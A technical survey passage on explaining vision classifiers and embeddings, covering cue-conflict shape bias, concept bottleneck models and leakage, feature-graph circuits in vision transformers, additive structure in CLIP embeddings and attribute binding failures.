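A latent can have an accurate label and still contribute almost nothing to a network's output. To explain a classification, we need to know which concepts determine it and how much of the result they leave unexplained. Some researchers test networks without examining their internals, using images in which two cues indicate different classes. Others build classifiers that must predict the class from named concepts. Still others describe a trained network as a graph of features.

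### Shape against texture

The claim that ImageNet classifiers rely mostly on texture comes from an experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first removed the texture from pictures of objects, leaving only silhouettes or edges, and found that networks recognized these much less often than people did. But networks often fail on any image that looks unlike their training data, so this was weak evidence. They then made *cue-conflict* images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of the 1,280 images shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. The *shape bias* is calculated only from answers that match one of the two cues:

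shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture)).

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape 200 times, the texture 600 times and something else 480 times therefore has a shape bias of 25%. People scored 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings reached 81%, so the architecture doesn't force a low shape bias. Ordinary ImageNet training doesn't require a network to rely much on shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

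The experiment has problems, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them. Style transfer puts texture on the background as well as the object, and the textures contain pieces of shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture around the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did.

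Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed the texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the contours of parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A modern training recipe raised ResNet-50 to 62%, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 reached 65%. They conclude that older networks depend on local shape, not texture. But the comparison is uneven because, by their own measures, the smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle leaves only about 18% of the shape.

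Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the ratio itself because it is the same for a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They instead test each cue with separate pictures, using ten classes that people recognize by shape (such as hourglasses) and ten that they recognize by texture (such as brain coral). A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all its predictions. For ResNet-50, texture's share of the total sensitivity was 0.49, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images. All the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models they tested significantly favoured shape. But because each picture contains only one cue, the test measures how well a network can use each cue, not which one determines the answer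 when both are present. Convolutional ImageNet classifiers do follow texture in the cue-conflict images, but that doesn't show that they need it in ordinary photographs.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that VLMs don't simply inherit their shape or texture bias from their vision encoder, and that prompts can shift the bias. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer VLMs on seven other cue conflicts in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. When a photograph had the name of a different object written across it, people chose the pictured object 67.5% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 56.7%, Qwen3.5-9B 88.0% and Gemma-4-12B 93.4%. Prompts that targeted the text made all three models choose the written word more than 98% of the time. Prompts worked much less well when the image combined the coarse structure of one photograph with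 the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse structure in 79.5% of cases and the three models in 44% to 60%, and no prompt made a model choose either cue more than 68% of the time. Probes on the image tokens could only weakly decode several of the cues that resisted prompting, so the language model may have received little information about them.

### Deciding by way of named concepts

A conflict test compares only the cues that the experimenter chose, so it can't show what share of a decision they account for together. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this problem by building a classifier in two steps:

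ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

The network *g* turns an image *x* into one score per attribute, and *f* computes the class from those scores without any other access to the image. For the bird photographs in CUB, *g* has 112 outputs for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and *f* is a single linear layer that chooses among 200 species. There are three ways to train the model:

- Independent training fits *g* to the attribute labels and *f* to the true attributes.
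- Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to its predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the class error plus λ times the attribute error.

The design lets a person correct an attribute by hand. Suppose the score for "cardinal" is red + 2 × crest and the score for "summer tanager", another red bird, is red + 1. For a photograph of a cardinal, *g* gives 0.9 for red but only 0.2 for crest. The scores are then 1.3 for cardinal and 1.9 for tanager, so the model wrongly chooses tanager. If a birdwatcher sees the crest and changes 0.2 to 1, the cardinal's score rises to 2.9 and the model chooses correctly. With this design, a person can set a concept to any value and see the resulting class scores, whereas TCAV estimates only how a class score responds to a tiny step along a concept's direction.

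When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy in classifying birds clearly improved, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. They also graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical concepts. Correcting just two of the ten reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the joint model's error before any correction was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On birds, a standard network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, the joint model 19.9%, the independent model 24.0% and the sequential model 24.3%. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the list of concepts. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained an independent model with only 22 bird attributes, and it identified 47.6% of the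 birds correctly. He calls a list complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the image *X* provides almost no further information about the class *Y* once the concepts *C* are known. He argues that real lists rarely meet this condition.

### Scores that carry more than their names

In a bottleneck model, the class depends on the image only through the attribute scores, but a score can contain information that its name doesn't mention. This is called *leakage*. Suppose half the birds in each of two species have a yellow belly, so belly colour gives no information about the species. *g* could still output 0.9 for yellow-bellied birds of species A and 0.8 for those of species B, and 0.2 and 0.1 for the plain birds of A and B. With a threshold of 0.5, every belly is classified correctly, yet *f* can infer the species from the exact score. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question,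 are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

Leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained neither. The correct answer was therefore always "no", which doesn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given only the two predicted probabilities, distinguished them with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how close an image is to the boundary of that class, so it partly encodes what the digit looks like.

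Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes most of this information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats independently trained models with rounded scores as free of leakage, and its leakage measures stay near zero for these models. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about the images.

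Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for one concept as

(I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y),

or zero if this is negative. It is the extra information that the predicted score ĉ has about the class *y*, compared with the true concept *c*, as a share of the class's entropy. In the yellow-belly example, the true concept provides no information and the score provides all of it, so the leakage is 1.

Correcting the concepts can also expose leakage, because replacing the exact scores with true values removes the information hidden in them. On artificial pictures of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted every concept and class correctly. With all concepts set to their true values, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points below it. Across eight datasets, the average leakage measure correlated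 with this shortfall at 0.49 to 0.84. However, this test can miss leakage, especially in models that represent each concept with a vector instead of a number.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable when the list of concepts is incomplete. He added 500 unlabelled units to the model with 22 attributes and penalized class errors that remained after all the attributes were set to their true values. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 73.3%, and correcting attributes by hand still helped. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in *f* with those of the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two independent models trained with different random seeds.

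This is a good reason to use such models, but it doesn't make their explanations more complete. Five hundred small weights can together affect a classification more than five large ones. The gain of 26 percentage points comes from information that the 22 names don't cover, so a user who reads only the named scores can't reconstruct those decisions.

### Substituting one attribute

Even without leakage, an attribute score may depend on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A bird classifier could recognize a blue jay by its overall appearance and then output "blue crown" because blue jays have one. Koh and colleagues' training labels encourage this shortcut because they give every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote.

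Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) test for it in *SUB* with 38,400 generated pictures of 33 bird species, each with one attribute changed. An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generate two pictures in parallel, one from that prompt and one from a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown. Early in the generation, they average the parts where the two nearly agree, and later they let the pictures diverge. They keep only the 10% of pictures in which a VLM is most confident of the new attribute, and people check samples of the result.

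The table gives percentages for the attributes in the test. The last column shows agreement with the species-level labels on ordinary CUB photographs:

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute no longer reported | Agreement on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8 | 51.6 | 95.9 |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.1 |
| Independent, with labels for each photograph | 32.8 | 73.6 | 81.6 |
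| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 79.4 |

Bader and colleagues emphasize that no bottleneck model detected the new attribute in even half of the pictures, the rate expected from random guessing. That comparison is a little harsh, because a model that rarely reports any attribute scores badly on the new one and well on the old one. One variant, with a separate network for each attribute, scored 0.4% on the new attribute and 100% on the old one. The concept embedding model, which represents concepts as vectors, averaged 66% across the two scores, so it responds to the change to some extent.

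The independent model still reported the old attribute in 48% of the pictures, although the attribute was no longer there. On ordinary photographs, its answers matched the species-level labels far more often than people's descriptions of the individual photographs did. We would expect both results if the model recognizes the species and infers the attributes from that.

The labels can't be the whole explanation, because six CLIP-style models also make this error. The models had to choose one attribute from a group, or none, so random guessing would find the new attribute 9.3% of the time. The best model, EVA-CLIP, found it in 46.8% of the pictures, compared with 92.4% for people. The six models chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of the pictures.

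### A vision transformer as a graph of features

Bottleneck models are built to be explained, but most classifiers in use are not. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) starts from a finished transformer and describes its activations after every layer with features from sparse autoencoders. Each feature becomes a node in a graph, along with an error node for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. An edge from feature *u* to feature *d* in the next layer has the importance

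I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′),

where *m* is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and *u*′ is the median value of *u* over the dataset. If *u* is 2 above its median, each unit of *u* raises *d* by 0.5 and each unit of *d* raises *m* by 3, the importance is 3. The researchers keep the *k* most important features in the last layer, then the *k* features in the layer before that contribute most to those, and so on back to the first layer. The result is a circuit for one image.

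With *k* = 3, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple has features for green in the early layers, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit by layer 8 and Granny Smiths specifically in layer 9. The circuit for "freight car" includes a misleading feature, graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. Removing such features for seven classes raised the network's score for telling the real object from images with only the misleading feature from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. This is evidence that the network used those features.

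*Faithfulness* measures how much of the class score a circuit preserves. If the score is 10 for the full model, 2 with every feature at its median and 9 with only the circuit's features active, the faithfulness is (9 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 87.5%. On 1,500 ImageNet images, the average was 94.1% for a supervised vision transformer, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Circuits made of single neurons averaged 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%, and random features about 30%. These figures are averages over many values of *k*, so the three-feature circuit for the apple may preserve much less. *Completeness* measures how much of the score disappears without the circuit, and it was over 99%. But removing random features gives 78% to 90%, so high completeness is weak evidence that the circuit is a complete explanation.

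A lot remains unexplained even when faithfulness is high. The edges are derivatives through the network's attention steps and MLPs, so they show that one feature raises another but not how the layer computes this. Error nodes have no names, and one appears in a circuit for detecting the left side of an object. People found features in the middle layers harder to interpret than early or late ones. The graph also averages each feature over all patches, which discards its location. A red apple on a green cloth could therefore activate the same "green" and "round" nodes as a green apple.

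### What a complete explanation would have to recover

A complete explanation would let someone predict a classifier's answers, including its mistakes, from named concepts. The completeness condition I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0 doesn't quite capture this, because *Y* is the true class. A list of attributes might identify every species perfectly and still not explain why a network confuses two of them when the background changes. The condition should instead be I(Ŷ; X | C) ≈ 0, where Ŷ is the network's answer. Faithfulness is the closest measure here because it compares a circuit with the network's score, even when the network is wrong, but it also counts features that no one can name.

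Concept names also have to stay correct when familiar attributes appear in new combinations. SUB tests whether they do, and leakage measures show whether a concept's score contains information beyond what its name describes. Shape bias only compares how often each of two chosen cues determines the classification, so it tests neither.

Finally, the explanation must include the rule that turns concepts into a class. A bottleneck model with a linear *f* gives this rule exactly, but its concept scores may be misnamed. The replacement graph gives only the strength of each connection for inputs near one image. A stricter test would combine these methods by changing one attribute in a picture, then checking whether the feature named after it changes and whether the class score changes by the amount the graph predicts.

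## How attributes of one object combine in an image embedding

The simplest way to combine reusable parts for colour and shape is to add them. In an *additive factorization*, the embedding of a picture of a red cube is

e(red, cube) = m + c(red) + s(cube),

where *m* is the average embedding, *c*(red) is what red adds to it and *s*(cube) is what being a cube adds. This applies the linear representation hypothesis to pictures in which each attribute has exactly one value. The vector *c*(red) has to be the same for cubes, spheres and birds.

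### Filling in a missing cell

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that pictures of coloured solids gave these invented values:

| | Cube | Sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (4, 1) | (4, 5) |
| Blue | (0, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Green | (2, 0) | no picture |

The embeddings of the four red and blue pictures average (2.5, 3). The two red ones average (4, 3), so *c*(red) is the difference, (1.5, 0). Similarly, *c*(blue) is (−1.5, 0), *s*(cube) is (−0.5, −2) and *s*(sphere) is (0.5, 2). Adding the mean and the parts for red and cube gives (3.5, 1), which is 0.5 away from the red cube's real embedding. The other three are also off by 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 27, so the parts explain 1 − 1/27, or 96%, of the variation (R²).

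To predict the embedding of a green sphere, we start with the green cube, subtract the vector for "cube" and add the vector for "sphere": (2, 0) − (−0.5, −2) + (0.5, 2) = (3, 4). If a picture of a green sphere has the embedding (3.3, 4.4), the error is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The prediction is closer to this picture than any other entry in the table, so a classifier that picks the nearest entry would label the picture correctly.

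Averaging wouldn't have isolated green's contribution, because the only green picture shows a cube and the "green" average would also contain the cube's contribution. Collections of photographs are likewise missing many combinations of attributes and objects.

### From captions to photographs

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, looked for additive structure in CLIP's text embeddings, where every cell of the table can be filled by writing a caption. They call the parts "ideal words" and prove that averaging over a full table gives the additive approximation with the smallest squared error. An ideal word differs from the embedding of the word itself. In "a green house", the noun affects what "green" means. When they averaged "green" over several objects and gave the result to an image generator, the averaged vector represented only the colour.

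They then classified photographs from MIT-States, which has 115 attributes and 245 kinds of object, or 28,175 possible pairs. CLIP identified the correct pair for 7.7% of the photographs using one caption per pair, and for 11.5% using ideal words, which required only 360 vectors. The approximation did better than the embeddings it approximates, perhaps because many of the captions make little sense. On UT-Zappos, a set of shoe photographs, the approximation did worse (10.8% against 12.4%).

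Trager and colleagues also explain when text embeddings should be additive. CLIP's probability for a caption, given an image, is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of their embeddings. The exponential of a sum is a product, so additive text embeddings give "red cube" a probability proportional to a factor for "red" times a factor for "cube". They prove that if the image embeddings span the whole space, the text embeddings are additive exactly when the model treats colour and shape as independent once the image is known. This independence is plausible for a picture of one object, but it fails for a red square beside a blue circle, where "red" makes "square" more likely.

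Image embeddings are harder to test, because two photographs of a red cube differ in lighting and background, and many combinations have few photographs or none. CLIP's embeddings also lie on a sphere, because they all have length 1, and adding them usually gives a vector off the sphere. To handle this curvature, *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) projects each embedding onto a flat space that touches the sphere at the average embedding, averages and adds the vectors there, and maps the sum back to the sphere. It gives more weight to photographs that fit their caption better, which reduces the noise. It reports that this method recognizes combinations better than the same procedure without the correction for curvature.

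Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, repeated the test with every possible pair as a candidate answer. The table gives the accuracy of a large CLIP model, in percent, on pairs for which it had no example photographs:

| Image set | One caption per pair | Sum of image parts | Image parts scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 8.0 | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| VAW-CZSL (varied scenes) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
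| Clothing16K | 94.8 | 63.8 | 95.4 |
| UT-Zappos | 21.9 | 29.5 | 18.0 |

These accuracies are low, but guessing on MIT-States would be right only 0.004% of the time. DINOv2, which never trained on text, reached 6.3% on that dataset with sums and 9.3% with separate scores, so this kind of structure doesn't require training on captions.

In the last column, Vaish and colleagues compare the image with the attribute vector and the object vector separately and add the two similarities. They conclude that recognizing new pairs doesn't require combining the parts. But the dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so both methods make the same comparisons and differ mainly in how much weight they give the vectors' lengths. The jump from 63.8% to 95.4% on clothing therefore reflects this weighting and isn't evidence against addition.

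UT-Zappos is the exception again. Its attributes are materials that go with particular types of shoe, and its embeddings vary little. Vaish and colleagues whitened the embeddings, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. This raised the accuracy of a close variant of the separate scoring from 22.9% to 36.8%, matching the accuracy of the sum. They regard this as causal evidence that low variance had kept accuracy down, but whitening also removes correlations between directions, and that may be why accuracy rose.

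### Attention heads for colour and shape

The architecture of a vision transformer also makes an image embedding a sum, because each layer adds its output to the class token. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits each attention layer's contribution further into a sum over heads and patches, with one vector for every combination of layer, head and patch. CLIP's final linear map puts each vector in the same space as the text embeddings, so it can be compared with captions.

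The importance of a group of terms can be measured by replacing it with its average over the ImageNet validation images. Replacing all the MLP terms this way lowered a large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. This leaves the 64 heads in the last four attention layers, which directly contribute most of the embedding.

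To label a head, their algorithm, TextSpan, starts from 3,498 descriptions, most of them generated by ChatGPT. It finds the description along which the head's output varies most, removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. Some heads get strikingly uniform lists:

- A colour head has "a charcoal gray color", "sepia-toned photograph" and "image with a red color".
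- A shape head has "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval".
- A texture head has "artwork with woven basket design" and "image with houndstooth patterns".
- Others specialize in the number of things, letters of the alphabet, animals, or where someone took the photograph.

The colour head evidently responds to the tone of the whole photograph as well as to the colour of an object. Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that lies along its 60 best descriptions and replaced everything else with averages. Accuracy on ImageNet was still 72.8%, so 60 directions per head out of 768 are enough for that task. The result is weaker evidence that the descriptions are the right names for those directions.

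A better test of the names uses Waterbirds, a dataset of images in which waterbirds and landbirds are pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often classifies the bird by its background, and its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 47.7%. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads they had labelled as location heads with averages, this worst-case accuracy rose to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five tries. Removing the location heads had the effect their labels predicted, although the effect was smaller in two other CLIP models (from 45.6% to 57.5% and from 37.2% to 43.3%).

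Vaish and colleagues report a larger gain on the same images, from 48.8% to 85.7%, by comparing each picture only with an average embedding for each type of bird. But they computed these averages from labelled photographs of the birds, while the baseline used only captions, so separating bird from background may account for only part of the gain.

Finding specialized heads doesn't establish an additive factorization. The sum over heads holds for any network of this design, even an untrained one. The colour head's output could serve as *c*(red) only if it were the same for a red cube and a red sphere, which the experiments don't test. The method also measures only each head's direct contribution to the embedding, although a head in layer 22 depends on what earlier layers computed. Many heads have no clear role. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points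 out that a model has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head encodes several. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) explains that transformers with other forms of attention need a modified procedure.

### Why generalization might require addition

The classification experiments show that additive parts are useful. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, make a stronger claim, that a model which handles new combinations reliably must have them. Their setting is a fixed encoder with a linear readout, such as a set of probes or CLIP's text embeddings. Someone trains the readout on pictures of some combinations and then uses it on all of them. They ask for three properties:

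- *Divisibility*: for every combination of values, there is a region of embedding space to which the readout gives exactly those labels.
- *Transferability*: after training on any valid training set, the readout labels every combination correctly, including those it never saw.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different valid sets assign the same probabilities to every image.

Transferability already implies divisibility. The theorem also assumes that every concept has two values, that each combination has one embedding, and that gradient descent trains the readout with the usual cross-entropy loss. A valid training set for *k* concepts is defined either as any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or as any combination together with the *k* others that differ from it in one concept, which makes *k* + 1. Under these assumptions, the embeddings must be additive, and the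 change from one colour to the other must be at right angles to the change from one shape to the other.

The red and blue rows of the invented table show why. When two classes are separable, gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which crosses the shortest line between the classes at its midpoint, at right angles. If we train a colour readout on the red cube and its two neighbours, the blue cube and the red sphere, the shortest line runs from the blue cube at (0, 1) to the red cube at (4, 1), so the boundary lies where the first number is 2. The blue sphere, which wasn't in the training set, is on that boundary at (2, 5), so the readout can't classify it and transferability fails. If we train on the blue sphere and its neighbours instead, the boundary moves to 3, so stability fails too.

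Moving the blue sphere to (0, 5) solves the problem. The difference between red and blue is then (4, 0) for both shapes, and every valid training set puts the boundary at 2. Additivity alone is not enough. If we instead leave the blue sphere at (2, 5) and move the red sphere to (6, 5), the table is additive, but the blue sphere is still on the first boundary. This is because going from cube to sphere now adds (2, 4), which changes the first coordinate, and the colour readout depends on that coordinate.

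The general proof uses the same idea. In a training set of *k* + 1 combinations, one value of each concept occurs in only one picture, and that picture must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Every combination is this lone picture in some valid training set. Stability requires the same readout for every valid set, so all red pictures must get the same colour score and all blue ones the opposite score, whatever their shape. Uselis and colleagues also show that the shortest line from the lone picture always ends at its counterpart, the picture that differs only in that concept. The change from blue to red is therefore the same vector for every shape, and it is at right angles to any change of shape. Conversely, additive embeddings with this property satisfy all three requirements.

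They also work out how many dimensions an embedding needs. Linear readouts can separate all combinations of *k* concepts only if the embedding has at least *k* dimensions, however many values each concept has. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three two-valued concepts. A stricter readout, which gives one fixed score whenever a value is present and another whenever it is absent, needs at least 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) dimensions for *n* values per concept. For three properties with 50 values each, the two minimums are 3 and 148. CLIP's embeddings have at least 512 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain its errors involving only a few attributes.

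### How additive real embeddings are

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families come to this ideal. They used three image sets that contain nearly every combination: PUG-Animal (rendered animals that vary in background, size and texture), dSprites (simple flat shapes) and MPI3D (real images of an object that varies in seven ways). For each model, they trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. They estimated the parts by averaging, as in the table above, and calculated R² within the directions that the probes use.

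The embeddings were whitened first because a single dominant direction can inflate R². In one artificial example, R² was 0.99 even though the embedding contained no information about the second of two concepts. Whitening lowered it to 0.56.

Additive parts explain about half of the variation in the trained models' embeddings, with R² values of about 0.4 to 0.6. For a network with random weights, R² was 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the image set, and always lower than for the trained models on the same set. The remaining variation is spread over many directions, so the additive rule is unlikely to be missing just one or two interactions between attributes.

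The test for right angles used the absolute cosine between the parts, where 0 means perpendicular. It averaged 0.09 to 0.12 between parts of different concepts and 0.53 to 0.55 between parts of the same concept. The random network had 0.32 between concepts. These results support the theorem less strongly than they appear to, because two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.03. Unrelated attributes could therefore come this close to perpendicular without any pressure to generalize.

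The parts for a single attribute usually lie in only a few dimensions. In one CLIP model, the parts for the sizes in dSprites lie almost on a straight line, while those for the orientations form a smooth curve in two dimensions. Additivity allows this because it restricts how attributes combine, not how the values of one attribute are arranged.

Models with a higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations in all three image sets. This relationship held when training used anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where accuracy was already near its maximum. It also appeared when CLIP's text embeddings replaced the trained probes, including on ImageNet-AO, a set of pictures that each combine an adjective with a noun, often an unusual one. ImageNet-AO is missing too many combinations for averaging, so the researchers found the parts by solving a system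 of linear equations.

Accuracy here is an average over separate classifiers, one per concept. If each of six classifiers is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all six are right for only about 53% of the pictures. A model can therefore score well on this measure and still often get at least one concept in a new combination wrong.

### What "requires" means

The theorem is sound, but the word "requires" in the paper's title depends on stability, the condition that readouts from every valid training set agree exactly on every image. A model that only has to answer correctly with one readout doesn't need additive embeddings. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings that a linear readout classifies perfectly in every combination, with R² values as low as 0.32. CLIP isn't trained to meet the stability condition. Its image encoder learns once, from one collection of images,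 and its text encoder supplies the readout. The researchers list the fixed encoder and the worst-case form of stability as limitations, and they leave approximate stability to future work.

The theorem also doesn't cover partial success, so an R² of 0.5 doesn't show that a model meets the requirements halfway or that it would generalize better if its R² rose. The correlation suggests that it would, but larger or better-trained models may improve on both measures, and the two measures share the same probes. A more convincing experiment would make one model's embeddings more additive, change nothing else, and test whether its accuracy on new combinations improves.

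Very different embeddings can also have an R² of 0.5. Half of the directions might be perfectly additive and the rest not additive at all, as in the artificial example that scored 0.56, or every direction might be additive to about the same degree. In the first case, some attributes would transfer to new objects without error and others would fail, but it is impossible to tell which from a single average.

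How well the additive parts explain a picture's embedding is only a rough guide to whether the model classifies that picture correctly. Uselis and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 often misclassified the ImageNet-AO pictures with the lowest R², but it classified some of them correctly. It also misclassified some of the pictures with the highest R².

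## Assigning attributes to the right object in a single embedding

Adding up concepts works for a picture of a single object, but with two objects the sum is a bag of concepts that does not record which attribute belongs to which object. CLIP often behaves as if its embeddings were bags of this kind. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it is about as likely to choose the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" as the correct one. Yet probes can read from its embeddings which colour goes with which shape. Researchers have attributed the failure to CLIP's neurons, the alignment between its image and text encoders, the way it combines concepts, and its use of a single comparison to score a caption.

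### What a sum loses

Take four invented concept vectors: red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), square = (2, 1) and circle = (1, 1). They add up to (7, 5) whichever colour goes with whichever shape, and no later computation can separate two scenes with the same embedding. Multiplying the colour and shape of each object, number by number, and adding these products as well restores the difference:

| | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
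|---|---|---|
| Sum of the concepts | (7, 5) | (7, 5) |
| Products within objects | (2, 2) + (3, 1) = (5, 3) | (6, 1) + (1, 2) = (7, 3) |
| Total | (12, 8) | (14, 8) |

The totals differ by (red − blue) × (square − circle), which is (−2, 1) × (1, 0) = (−2, 0). They match in the second coordinate because "square" and "circle" match there. A product therefore helps tell the scenes apart only in coordinates where both the colours and the shapes differ.

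Multiplication isn't the only solution. We can write any object's vector as

u(red, square) = c(red) + s(square) + r(red, square),

where the remainder *r* is whatever the sum of concepts leaves out. The concept parts cancel when we compare the two scenes, so the embeddings differ whenever

r(red, square) + r(blue, circle) ≠ r(blue, square) + r(red, circle).

If *r* is a product, the rule for computing it also works for a green circle that never appeared in training. But *r* could just as well come from a table of unrelated numbers, with one entry for each kind of object, which would be enough to tell apart the kinds of objects seen in training but wouldn't help with new ones.

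A dual encoder needs remainders in both its text and image embeddings, and they have to match. If the text encoder only adds object and attribute vectors, the two captions get the same embedding, and therefore the same score for any image. If the image encoder only adds them, the two pictures get the same embedding, and the model chooses the same caption for both.

### How the failure came to light

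An early benchmark, *Winoground* (2022), tests binding with photographs. It has 400 sets of two images and two captions, according to *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023). The two captions in each set use the same words in a different order. A model passes the group test if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. This requires both correct pairings to score higher than both wrong ones, which would happen one time in six (17%) with random scores.

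In *When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022), CLIP passed 7% of the sets in a test. A bag of concepts should do worse than chance, as CLIP did, because its embeddings of the two captions in a set would be almost the same. The image that better fits the shared words will then score higher with both captions, so the model fails the set.

*Winoground* is difficult for reasons besides binding. People passed 91% of the sets in which both images come from one series, and CLIP passed none. Even people passed only 41% of the sets that *Winoground* classes as pragmatic. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording.

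*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger benchmark, ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. ARO's tests of attributes and relations offer two captions per image, and its tests of word order offer five, according to *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023). Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training never required it to bind attributes to objects, because a list of concepts is usually enough to find the right caption among thousands of unrelated ones. They therefore added *hard negatives* to the training, which are wrong captions made from the words of the right one. The resulting model, NegCLIP, chooses the right caption 71% of the time for attributes and 81% for relations, compared with 63% on both for CLIP.

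Some of that gain may have nothing to do with images. A model can choose "the horse is eating the grass" over "the grass is eating the horse" without using the image. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak et al., 2024) avoided this problem by using rendered shapes and wrong answers that were as plausible as the right one. CLIP had to choose among five labels, each naming one object, such as "red cube". It was right 92% of the time when the picture contained one object, but only 31% of the time when it contained two, where guessing gives 20%. In 98% of its errors on two-object pictures, it still had either the colour or the shape right. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 87% on the pairs of colour and shape used in training, but accuracy on held-out pairs fell to 0.25%.

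Lewis and colleagues also replaced the text encoder with explicit formulas that combine a colour vector and a shape vector, and trained these vectors to match CLIP's frozen image embeddings. For two-object scenes, multiplication scored 87% on the training pairs but 0.13% on new ones. Addition stayed near chance on new pairs. Multiplying vectors on the text side evidently doesn't generalise to new pairs if the image embeddings don't follow the same rule.

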